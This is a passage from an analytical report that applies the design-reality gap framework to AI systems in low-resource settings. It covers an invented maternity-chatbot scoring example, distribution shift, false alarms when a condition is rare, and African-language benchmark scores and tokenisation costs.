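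The model also doesn't explain why the gaps arise. Masiero proposes seven kinds of root cause: informational, technological, financial, organisational, cultural, historical and institutional. For Kerala, Masiero's explanation is politics. The launch came shortly before the 2011 state elections, in a state with a long tradition of active citizens, and voters could see a kiosk but not a faster back office. A lack of information, technology or money seems a less likely cause. The designers had worked closely with the food department, so they probably knew where the delays were. States with less technology already used similar software, and the designers' own staff said that computerising the inspector's office would have cost no more than other systems the state was buying. The political explanation is plausible, but it rests heavily on timing and on ruling out the alternatives. It was also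 drawn from one case after the fact, a weakness it shares with the model it extends.

Vaidya, Myers and Gardner, in *The design – reality gap*, examine how the strategies of the groups involved affect ICT-for-development projects. *Assessment of E-Government Projects*, a study of large Indian projects, finds Heeks's design-reality gap model useful but inadequate for projects this complex. In a review of the wider field, Avgerou distinguishes research that treats these projects as technology transferred and adapted to local conditions from research that treats them as part of global politics and economics. Heeks's model belongs mostly to the first group.

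Heeks does consider power, however. The article on Africa describes how donors gain leverage by supplying much of a government's income, and how software sellers who know far more than their clients can dictate what a government buys. The 1998 workshop report adds that systems often lapse when donors or consultants move on. These observations help explain why gaps persist even when everyone can see them. But the seven ratings don't cover these factors, so a project could score well and still collapse when the grant ends.

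Projects in rich countries fail too. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* calls the £12.4 billion computer programme of Britain's National Health Service quite possibly the world's largest e-government failure. It classes the programme as a partial failure but says later assessments might be more favourable. The government began to dismantle the programme in 2011. This case weakens the claim that foreign design is the main problem, though it doesn't refute the model, which Heeks and colleagues developed partly from British hospitals. Heeks's shares cover only developing countries. To find out how much foreign design adds, researchers would need to judge imported and locally designed systems by the same standard, ideally in both rich and poor countries.

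### What the model can predict

The model is most useful for predicting specific obstacles to use. Before Peru's laptops arrived, an evaluator could have found out that the schools had no internet, that the software didn't follow the curriculum and that parents were worried about paying for damage. Project staff could have acted on each point. The surveys Heeks collected contain many failures of this kind, in which people never used a system or soon stopped.

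The seven-dimension framework is much less able to predict whether people who do use a system will benefit. Pupils in Peru used their laptops and applicants in Kerala used the kiosks, but the results were disappointing. To foresee this, someone would have had to trace each step from use to result. In Kerala that meant following an application until it stopped moving, and in Peru it meant asking what a child would do on the laptop that would teach fractions. The seven dimensions can help describe what went wrong at a step, but an evaluator has to find that step first.

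Nobody has shown that a project with a gap score of 40 out of 70 fails more often than one with a score of 25. It is therefore better to treat a large gap as a reason to find out what would have to change, who would have to change it, and whether they have any reason to.

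## Does the design-reality gap explain AI failures too?

An AI system needs power, staff and money like any other software, so Heeks's seven dimensions apply to it fairly easily. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach* similarly draws on decades of technology projects to argue that a new tool's success depends on how it fits into existing systems.

The information dimension changes most. For Kerala's ration cards, it covered the forms and records that passed through the system. For a trained model, it also covers the data that developers used to train and test it, because most of the model's design comes from that data. Management now includes who may change the model or switch it off. The budget has to cover a fee for each message and new tests whenever the model changes.

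*From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) treats a model that predicts illness as one component of a larger intervention, which also includes the interface, the decisions staff make and the upkeep (tracking versions, handling incidents, cybersecurity). Family doctors using CanRisk, which estimates the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, reported that filling it in took longer than a typical appointment, which is a process gap however accurate the predictions are.

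Heeks's framework compares one design with one place, but an AI system usually has at least two designers, one for the general model and one for the application. The company that built the model may never have thought about rural clinics, so an evaluator has to look for assumptions in both the model and the application.

### An invented example: a maternity chatbot

Suppose a charity offers a maternity chatbot through a rural clinic. This example, including the scores below, is invented. The charity rents a language model from an American company, writes a prompt telling it to pass urgent cases to a nurse, and tests it on 500 questions in English. The clinic has two nurses, who go home at five, and electricity for about half the day. Most of the women have basic phones and write in a mixture of English and a local language.

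| Dimension | What to compare in an AI system | The invented clinic | Gap (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Training and test data, against what users will send | Tested on full English sentences, but women send a few words in two languages | 8 |
| Technology | Devices, power and signal | Needs a smartphone, which most women lack | 7 |
| Processes | Where the output enters people's work, and what happens next | Urgent cases appear on a screen that nobody has the job of checking | 6 |
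| Objectives and values | What developers treated as a good answer, against what users and staff want | Everyone wants safe births, though the nurses worry about extra work | 2 |
| Staffing and skills | People who can judge answers, take over cases and fix faults | Needs a nurse at all hours, but has none after five | 8 |
| Management systems and structures | Who may change the system, and who answers for its mistakes | The district supervises the clinic but not the chatbot | 4 |
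| Other resources | Fees, retesting and repairs, plus whatever the advice takes for granted | The grant lasts 18 months, and few women can pay for transport to hospital | 6 |

The total is 41 out of 70, in Heeks's band for projects that might fail totally or might well be partial failures. Using text messages would reduce the technology gap to perhaps 2, since they work on basic phones. The charity could also replace the clinic's screen with one helpdesk shared by many clinics and staffed at night, which might reduce the processes gap to 3 and the staffing gap to 4. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* describes a precedent for both changes, a platform that the nonprofit Jacaranda Health runs in Kenya. It works by text message and has a clinical helpdesk that answers mothers' questions in order of urgency.

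To narrow the information gap, the charity could base the answers on national guidelines and test them on real messages from local women. This takes more work than it sounds. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp maternity chatbot for India that draws on vetted Indian guidelines and sends a text written by experts when a message suggests danger. In tests on messages from 150 made-up patients in each of English, Hindi and Assamese, the chatbot recognised 239 of the 270 cases that needed care that day or sooner. It missed one immediate emergency in Hindi, three in Assamese and none in English. The emergency texts were also only in English at first, so a woman who wrote in Assamese might not have been able to read hers.

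If similar work brought the invented clinic's information gap down to 4, and the health ministry agreed to take over the running costs, bringing other resources down to 4, the total would be 23. A shared helpdesk also makes it less clear who is responsible for a bad answer, so management should probably go up to 5, for a total of 24. In Heeks's scheme that is still a possible partial failure, and some women would still have no way to get to hospital.

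### What machine learning changes

Reading a customs system's forms or asking its programmers can reveal what it assumes, but nobody wrote down most of the assumptions in a trained model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. In effect, it needed a doctor to have judged the lesion already. No programmer would have chosen that rule, and it makes the classifier least useful in clinics without a skin specialist.

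Hidden assumptions can also get into the tests. Jha and colleagues used a second language model to grade the chatbot's answers. Early versions of this grader agreed with human experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because they marked Indian guidelines as wrong. Agreement improved once the researchers gave the grader the guideline passages and told it to check whether the passages supported the answer.

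A clinic that rents a model over the internet can lose it overnight, whereas a clinic that installed a program in 2000 kept it until somebody replaced it. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic took its two newest models offline to comply with a US government directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that access returned worldwide about two weeks later. Most helplines probably noticed nothing, since only the newest models went offline, but users had no say in the decision.

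Application builders swap models too. Jha and colleagues ran their controlled tests with GPT-4-Turbo and launched with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their test scores don't strictly apply to the chatbot people use. Because of such swaps, a gap rating for an AI system goes out of date faster than one for a customs database. Jha and colleagues check their live system every week, which a small charity might struggle to do.

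On the other hand, language models are easy to adapt locally. India's forest officers could hardly rewrite their mapping software, but a charity can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, for instance to make the chatbot ask how many weeks pregnant a woman is. Fine-tuning takes more work but still doesn't need a new system. In this respect a language model is shallowly inscribed, like a word processor. But it is also deeply inscribed, because what it has learned about normal clinics carries over to every task. A prompt can correct some of this if somebody notices the problem, but it can't make up for a clinic having no nurse at night.

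Users do a lot of the adapting themselves. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and could classify the answers of 385. Of these, 52% reported problems with language or culture, 43% with connections, data costs or devices, 34% with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, and 14% with having to learn how to phrase requests. People who had received unreliable answers were more likely to check what the AI told them (92%, compared with 81% of the others), though checking doesn't help with problems like a slow connection.

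The survey included only people who already use AI, so it probably understates the connection problem. It also had no comparison group in a rich country, where people get unreliable answers too.

### Distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers have their own account of the mismatch between design and place, and it comes with a formula. Let x be an input, such as a patient's blood results, y the right answer, and f(x) the model's answer. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the cost of that answer, in the simplest case 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If P is the distribution of cases in the training data and Q the distribution in the clinic, the two expected errors are:

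R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)] for the training distribution

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)] for the local distribution

E means the average over all the cases that could come up. Developers usually test a model on cases held back from the training data, which estimates R_P. The clinic needs to know R_Q, and the two may not be close.

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe the ways P and Q can differ. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input doesn't, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. In a label shift, a condition becomes more or less common but looks the same in the people who have it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained when a disease was rare and then used in an outbreak. In a concept shift, the same input needs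 a different answer. MATRI's grader had this problem because the right answer to some questions in India differs from the one a general model has learned.

A condition can also look different because people measure it differently. Butler and colleagues imagine a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that fails at a second hospital. Investigators try the standard correction, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it hardly helps. The second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to recalibrate the measurements rather than collect more data of the old kind.

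In practice several shifts usually happen together. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested COVID-19 detection models at two hospitals in Vietnam. The models used blood tests and vital signs and had been trained on British patients. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The models scored 0.76 to 0.82 at the British hospitals. In Vietnam the neural network scored 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi.

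COVID-19 was far more common among the Vietnamese patients, at 75% and 65% compared with 4 to 12% in Britain. That alone can't explain the drop in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of patients infected, so the patients or their records must have differed in other ways too. Both Vietnamese hospitals specialise in infectious diseases and took the most severe cases, so their uninfected patients were probably very ill as well. The data also contained some barely plausible values, such as a haemoglobin reading of 11 grams per litre. The study therefore compares ordinary hospitals with specialist ones as much as a rich country with a poorer one.

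In Heeks's terms, distribution shift falls mostly under information, and partly under technology where the equipment differs. Distribution shift is more precise than a score out of 10, and a hospital can estimate R_Q from a sample of its own patients. But the formula covers only whether the answers are right, so a chatbot that nobody can reach could still have a very low R_Q.

### Why an accurate test can mislead where a condition is rare

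Suppose a test flags 90% of people who have a condition (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (90% specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each of two places.

| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 16% |

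The last row is the positive predictive value, which equals (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)], where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. In the second place, more than four in five alarms are false, and a busy nurse may well start ignoring them. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this problem, because the test makes exactly 100 mistakes per 1,000 people in both places. For the same reason, R_P and R_Q are equal when every mistake counts equally.

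Real tools have the same difficulty. *MalariaNet* describes a small malaria detector with about 94% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Only 15 to 27% of its positive results would be correct where fewer than 1% of people have malaria, compared with 66 to 90% where 5 to 20% of people have it. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* describes a model that looks for patients whose HIV treatment isn't controlling the virus. It scored poorly at some clinics, more often because few patients there had uncontrolled virus than because the model had failed. The suggested remedy is to let each clinic set the cut-off according to how many patients it can follow up.

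A clinic has to know its local prevalence to do any of this well. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that detecting a change in prevalence takes local cases with confirmed diagnoses, which are scarce. Some methods estimate prevalence without such cases. Correcting for the change doesn't always require retraining the whole model.

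The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new place, and they may not. In Ho Chi Minh City, the British neural network flagged 91% of infected patients but also 86% of uninfected ones. About 76% of its flags were correct, compared with 75% if it had flagged every patient.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Some failures in a new place don't come from any identifiable gap. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but have learned different things. The training data doesn't determine which pattern a model should rely on, so that can depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

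Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, identical except for the random starting numbers in the last stage of training. The ten scored about the same on the usual test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The researchers also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them did well, scoring from 0.87 to 0.90, but they differed greatly in how closely they linked jobs to gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in each job in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

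Two clinics could install models with the same training data, test score and gap in all seven dimensions and still get different results, which Heeks's ratings can't account for. A good result with one version of a model is therefore weaker evidence about the next version than it seems. The models studied were small by current standards, so today's may vary more or less. Either way, the remedy is to test the exact model a clinic will use, on that clinic's own cases.

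### Missing data, missing control or a matter of time?

A common explanation for such failures is that the training data left people out. The Vietnamese results partly support this, since fine-tuning on local patients raised the neural network's score from 0.58 to 0.71 in Ho Chi Minh City and from 0.52 to 0.65 in Hanoi. But the scores are still modest, and Butler and colleagues note that even models trained on large datasets can fail when the place where they are used differs from the place where they were trained.

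Data is sometimes a smaller problem than local infrastructure. *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* (Salazar-Garcés, Morales-Urrutia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of AI for breast cancer treatment. One model, which predicts response to a type of cancer drug, performed almost as well on Chinese patients (AUROC 0.980) as on American data (0.996). Projects in poorer countries reported faster treatment, but missing electronic records and too little laboratory capacity limited the gains.

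Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, emphasize ownership and institutions. They argue that balanced training data isn't enough if the hospital can't inspect, retrain or withdraw the model and doesn't own the data it generates. They cite a review of guidance on buying and monitoring AI in which 84% of the frameworks covered planning, 24% covered continuous improvement and none covered when to retire a system.

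Another of their examples is India's subsidised food system, which Kerala's ration cards serve. Fingerprint checks fail most often for women, older people and manual labourers, whose fingerprints are worn, and poor connections cause more failures. More training data would do little about a dropped connection. A rule letting shopkeepers hand over the rice when a check fails would help more, but somebody needs the authority to make it.

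Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that the Global South lacks money for AI audits more than the skill to do them, because nobody there is required or paid to check AI systems once they are in use. They want development funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants. Their foundation, Eticas, specialises in such audits and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the proposal still seems sensible.

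The institutional view explains why failures persist better than it explains why they happen. A clinic that can't change or check a model can't correct its mistakes. But a district that owned its chatbot outright would still have to find out that the chatbot missed emergencies in Assamese. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues assemble other people's findings and don't compare places that control their models with places that don't. They also trace failures to data, context, the model's internal workings and infrastructure, a list that, like Heeks's seven dimensions, is broad enough to fit almost any failure.

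A third possibility is that general progress in AI will close most of the gaps without much local effort. The arithmetic of rare conditions partly supports this. At 2% prevalence, raising both sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 99% increases the share of flags that are correct from 16% to 67%. Imported models already work well in some places. *From theoretical models to practical deployment* reports that a model trained on eye photographs from Singapore remained effective in Zambia. *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (2026) found that general language models could give reliable and culturally sensitive answers to routine maternity questions in India. MATRI's pilot randomly assigned about 30,000 users to either a new chatbot, which was an imported model with local guidelines, or the older scripted system. Those given the new chatbot sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages. People wanted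 to use it, but the result doesn't show that it made anyone healthier.

Progress of this kind mostly affects the information dimension. If a flawless model cut the invented clinic's information gap from 8 to 0, the total would fall from 41 to 33 and stay in the same band. Better models might narrow some other gaps, for example by handling voice calls from basic phones, but they can't provide night staff or extend a grant.

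Better data and better models should therefore reduce wrong answers the most, while local control matters more for noticing the errors that remain. To find out which matters more in practice, a funder could give some clinics a much better model and others the old model with a staffed helpdesk and the right to change it. None of these studies made that comparison.

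## How well do language models handle African languages?

Researchers have put similar questions to successive generations of models, so language is a good test of whether better models will close most gaps without much local effort. The best models of late 2026 score almost as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English on a widely used exam. Cheaper models still lag, and most of Africa's 2,000 or so languages have no test of this kind.

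### AfroBench

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), one of the broadest sets of tests, combines 22 datasets, all but one of which already existed, and covers 15 kinds of task and 64 African languages. The paper was last revised in June 2025, and most of the models it tests date from 2024. Testing GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, cost about $2,500, and such costs limited the number of models tested.

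AfroBench also has a cheaper version, AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven tasks in 14 African languages and English. The tasks are to sort sentences by topic, work out what a user wants (such as "freeze account"), judge whether one sentence follows from another, answer questions about a passage, answer exam questions, solve primary-school maths problems, and translate into the language being tested. For the first six, the score is essentially the percentage of right answers. The translation score, chrF++, measures how much the model's translation overlaps with a human one in words and short runs of letters. The average of all seven scores is therefore not a percentage, but it can be used to compare models.

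Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) report scores for several later models in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. The team works with Masakhane, a network of researchers who develop technology for African languages.

| Model | Year | English | Average of 14 African languages | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
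| GPT-4o | 2024 | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

Newer models have replaced all six, but the table shows how misleading an English score can be. Google's Gemma models are free to download, which might appeal to a charity that wants to run its own system. Gemma 2 was less than five points behind GPT-4o in English but more than 22 points behind in the African languages.

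The gap narrowed between 2024 and 2025, though by less than the last column suggests. It shrank by five points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, but the average in the African languages rose by only one point. Most of the change came from a lower English score, and much of that fall came from the exam questions, where English accuracy dropped from 88.0% to 71.4%. A newer model is unlikely to know that much less. Llama 4, another downloadable model from 2025, scored 11.2% on the same English questions, when guessing among four options would get about 25%. The scoring software probably failed to read some of the answers. The improvement from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is more convincing, since the African average rose by nine points while the English one barely moved.

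### Differences between tasks and languages

GPT-4.1's scores from 2025 show which tasks suffered most.

| Task | English | African languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working out what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Sorting by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Judging whether a sentence follows | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Questions about a passage | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Exam questions | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Primary-school maths | 82.4 | 59.9 |
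| Translating into the language | 73.1 | 47.3 |

A helpline that only had to sort messages into categories such as "bleeding" and "appointment" would have worked almost as well in these languages as in English. Reasoning was harder, and translating into African languages was hardest, because the model had to write the language as well as understand it. The translation score of 47.3 is on a different scale from the others and isn't the percentage of sentences the model got right, but English scored much higher on the same scale.

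The maths results suggest that models struggle mostly with the language rather than the maths. Gemma 2 27B solved 85.6% of the problems in English and 30.6% of the same problems in African languages. In one problem, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five don't grow. When Ojo and colleagues gave GPT-4o this problem in Yoruba, it answered 30, failing to subtract the five that didn't grow. After seeing eight worked examples, it reasoned correctly to 25. But across all the AfroBench tasks, adding examples raised GPT-4o's average only slightly, from 57.1 to 58.8, and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 56.2 to 49.9.

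GPT-4o's scores vary widely among African languages. On three tasks (exam questions, maths and judging whether one sentence follows from another), it averaged 74.4 in Swahili and 37.0 in Wolof, the main language of Senegal. In Lingala it scored 32.7% on the sentence task, which is no better than chance because the task has three possible answers.

GPT-4o sometimes replied in the wrong language. Azime and colleagues prompted it in many languages and used software to identify the language of each reply. It answered reliably in French, Portuguese and Swahili, but often failed or switched to English when they wrote in Fon, Sotho, Swati, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara. Someone who reads only Tigrinya can't use an English answer, even a correct one. The software may have misidentified some replies, because such programs also make more mistakes with African languages.

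### Scores in 2026

*Where Are We?* (2025) introduced Sahara, another large collection of African-language tests, with a public leaderboard from UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was at the top with 55.67, while GPT-5 had 50.03 and GPT-4.1 had 36.04. That is a large improvement between two GPT models released only about four months apart, though GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5. These scores cover only African languages, so they show that models are improving but not whether their performance is catching up with their performance in English.

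Models have also become better at analysing grammar. *AfriSUD* (2026) tests whether a model can identify which other word each word in a sentence depends on. Given one example, GPT-4o chose correctly 46.1% of the time, GPT-5.2 56.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.7%.

The clearest sign of catching up comes from MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. In June 2026, Anthropic's web page *Multilingual support* listed each Claude model's score as a percentage of its score in English. An updated version in November gave figures for the newest models.

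| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (large, 2025) | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small, 2025) | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (large, 2026) | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small, 2026) | 94.0 | 87.0 |

If each model answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, Haiku 4.5 would get about 47% right in Yoruba, Haiku 5.5 about 78% and Fable 5.2 about 89%. The two versions of the page used different translations of the exam, so the comparison isn't exact, but a new translation seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

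For the largest models, the gap on this exam has almost gone in two of Africa's best-documented languages. A charity that answers thousands of messages is more likely to pay for a small model, and for small models the gap is still noticeable in Yoruba. Anthropic also ran the November tests at the highest effort setting, which lets a model work on each question for longer, and a helpline might not want to pay or wait for that.

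Models still seem to write poorly in languages with less available text. *Nsanku* (May 2026) tested 19 models on translating Ghanaian languages. The best model averaged 26.88 and the median model about 13.67, and none was both strong and consistent across languages. The best downloadable model was about six points behind the best commercial one, a smaller gap than in earlier tests.

In November, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reported that, across seven models, accuracy on AfriMMLU, a version of the exam in African languages, was half the English figure. Anthropic's scores were better, but AfriMMLU includes harder languages such as Wolof and Lingala, and the seven models were probably weaker.

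The same paper tested how well the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A helpline could let a model answer when it is confident and pass everything else to a nurse, but this only works if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The AUROC for confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The difference nearly disappeared when the English set included only questions hard enough to bring accuracy down to the African level. So confidence seems to be a poor guide on hard questions in any language, and a question that is easy in English can be hard in an African language. A nurse would therefore receive many questions the model could have answered, while some wrong answers would still go straight to patients.

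### Too little text, and some of it mislabelled

Most models learn largely from text that companies collect from the web, and little of it is in African languages. Azime and colleagues examined FineWeb2, a collection of more than four billion documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 605 million of them and French for 332 million, while all African languages together account for less than 0.5%, or at most about 23 million. These are unevenly distributed, with the most in Moroccan Arabic, followed by Afrikaans. Wikipedia has editions in 53 African languages, but together they hold less than 5% of its articles.

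Language models usually do better in African languages that have more text. Ojo and colleagues compared models' scores in 14 languages with the amount of text in one web collection, which had about 2.4 gigabytes of Swahili and 5 megabytes of Wolof, nearly 500 times less. Swahili had the highest scores and Wolof the lowest. Azime and colleagues ranked the 14 languages by how much text each had in a different collection, FineWeb2. The order was similar to a ranking by GPT-4o's topic-sorting scores (a correlation of 0.85) and fairly similar to one by its translation scores (0.64). They treat these figures with caution because 14 languages is a small sample.

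*Where Are We?* traces the shortage of text back to language policies like Kenya's. If so, model developers don't simply have to accept the shortage, though they can't fix it quickly.

Some of the text may also be labeled with the wrong language. Before developers train a model, they use software to guess the language of billions of web pages. When a language has few pages, even a low error rate can fill much of its data with text in other languages. Suppose the web has a billion English pages and 100,000 Wolof pages, and the software mislabels one English page in 10,000 as Wolof. That adds 100,000 English pages to the Wolof data, so even if the software finds every real Wolof page, half of the data is English.

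Those numbers are invented, and the available evidence on mislabelling is indirect. Azime and colleagues report how often language models could identify a text's language. For African languages, Gemma 3 27B was right 62.9% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 69.6% and GPT-4o 80.0%, the lowest scores for any region. All three scored above 94% for western, northern and southern Europe. These are chatbots rather than the programs that sort web pages, but languages that resemble each other and have little written text are probably difficult for both, so counts of web pages in African languages are uncertain.

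### What extra tokens cost

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces called tokens. Developers typically build a tokeniser by starting with tiny units of text and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur most often in a sample. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay in several pieces. Text in a script that rarely appears in the sample can break down into units smaller than a letter.

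This matters because companies charge by the token, models write one token after another, and there is a limit to how many tokens a model can take in at once. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured the effect for 20 African languages, mainly with FLORES, a set of sentences that professional translators have put into some 200 languages. The measure is

premium = tokens per word in the language ÷ tokens per word in English

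The tokeniser that OpenAI uses for GPT-5 produces 8.97 tokens per word in Amharic and 1.22 in English, or about 7.4 times as many for Amharic. The tokeniser of Google's newer Gemma 4 produces 3.04 in Amharic and 1.23 in English, or about 2.5 times as many.

The table uses the GPT-5 tokeniser and June 2026 prices of $2.50 per million tokens the user sends and $10 per million tokens the model writes. The costs are for a million exchanges a month, each with 1,000 words from the user and 1,000 from the model. N'Ko is an alphabet for the Mande languages of West Africa.

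| Language | Tokens per word | Premium | Words that fit in 128,000 tokens | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.22 | 1.00 | 105,000 | $183,000 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 78,000 | $247,000 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 1.54 | 68,000 | $281,000 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 57,000 | $339,000 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 2.26 | 47,000 | $412,000 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 14,000 | $1,345,000 |
| N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 | 12,000 | $1,630,000 |

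The model also writes more slowly by the same ratio, so if it takes two seconds to write a reply in English, it takes about 15 seconds to write one with the same number of words in Amharic. The limit on words matters most when an application pastes long documents, such as clinical guidelines, into each request.

A large bank might handle a million exchanges of 1,000 words each way, while a small helpline might handle 20,000 messages a month, with 50 words in and 50 out. At the same prices, the helpline's bill would be about $1,350 a year in Amharic and $183 in English. The Amharic bill is over seven times as large, but probably still less than the cost of a nurse. Long instructions and guidelines would add to both bills. African organisations also face exchange-rate risk, because companies set these prices in dollars. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the dollar rose from about 900 to 1,360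 Nigerian naira, so the same bill became about 51% more expensive in naira.

Somide describes the premium as what speakers pay for the same meaning, but the formula counts tokens per word, and a single Zulu or Amharic word can mean as much as several English words. If an Amharic translation needed only seven words for every ten in English, the premium for the same meaning would fall from 7.4 to about 5.2 (7.4 × 0.7). Somide acknowledges that word counts can inflate the figure for some languages, and other measures put the scripts in the same order. The premium for Amharic is evidently large, but probably smaller than 7.4 for a whole message.

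Tokenisers can improve quickly. Amharic's tokenisation premium fell from 9.7 with Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.1 with Llama 4, which has a larger vocabulary and was trained on far more multilingual text. For N'Ko, ten of the eleven tokenisers gave premiums between 8.6 and 8.9, including the one with the largest vocabulary. The exception was the Chinese model Qwen 3, with a premium of about 6.0, probably because its vocabulary includes some N'Ko.

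The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does. Somide puts the large Amharic workload at $49,500 a year with Gemma 4, less than the English one with GPT-5, because Gemma 4 uses fewer tokens and each token costs less. Somide also suggests that switching models shouldn't predictably reduce quality, since the premium had no clear link to GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 languages. Wolof, for example, has a low premium and very low accuracy, while Amharic has a high premium and middling accuracy. But this compares languages on a single model, so it can't show whether Gemma 4 answers Amharic questions as well as GPT-5 does. A charity would need to test both.

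Another option is to translate each message into English, let the model answer in English and translate the answer back. *IrokoBench*, which has tests in 17 African languages, found that translating the questions into English first helped the larger models. This approach avoids some of the extra tokens, but translation errors carry over into the answer. Translating the answer back is also a problem, because translating into African languages was GPT-4.1's weakest task.

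### How the benchmarks mislead

Most of these tests began as English questions. Translating them lets researchers compare the same questions across languages, but the results depend on the quality of the translations. Azime and colleagues attribute some of the low translation scores in Yoruba to known problems in FLORES. Two other datasets in AfroBench-Lite, for sorting by topic and for questions about a passage, reuse FLORES sentences, so one bad translation can affect three of the seven tasks. Somide found almost identical token premiums in FLORES and the topic dataset, but this is weak confirmation because the sentences are largely the same. News articles from a separate collection are a better check, and they gave a very similar ranking for 12 languages.

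Translated questions also keep their original subject matter. The Yoruba maths problem is still about Ryan's garden, which hardly affects the arithmetic. Subject matter is more important in MMLU, which includes American history and law. A high score in Yoruba may show that a model knows what an American student knows and can express it in Yoruba, but it doesn't show that the model knows Nigeria's vaccination schedule or which local words women use for blurred vision. AfriMMLU covers only five subjects, so it can't show this either.

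The Ghanaian translation scores are based on Bible text, so they may not show how well a model would translate other material, such as a message about a feverish child. Siwu and Chumburung, which have fewer speakers than Twi, scored higher (25.73 and 23.06, compared with 21.82). *Nsanku* suggests that this partly reflects the quality and completeness of the Bible translations it used as reference answers. Models may also have seen Bible text in training, since it is often among the few long texts available in a small language.

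Ojo and colleagues can't rule out that models saw some of AfroBench's questions in training, because companies seldom publish their training data. Translation scores are also uncertain because the metric chrF++ rewards overlap with one human translation. If the human wrote "The clinic is closed on Sundays" and the model writes the equivalent of "The health centre doesn't open on Sunday", the score drops although the meaning is the same. Better measures exist, but they don't work for many African languages.

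Some testing choices make the models look better than they would in ordinary use. Ojo and colleagues tried up to five wordings of the instructions for each task and reported the best result. This kept one unsuitable wording from lowering a model's score, but an ordinary user gets only one attempt. The test sentences are also tidy and in a single language, whereas the women in the invented maternity example write a few words in a mixture of two.

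Limited coverage is probably the most serious weakness in the evidence. About 60% of AfroBench's languages appear in fewer than five of its datasets, so their scores are a poor guide to how a chatbot would perform. Anthropic's page lists only two languages from south of the Sahara, Swahili and Yoruba. Good scores in those two are weak evidence that a model can handle Fon or Luo, for which there is much less text.

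### Which languages are ready?

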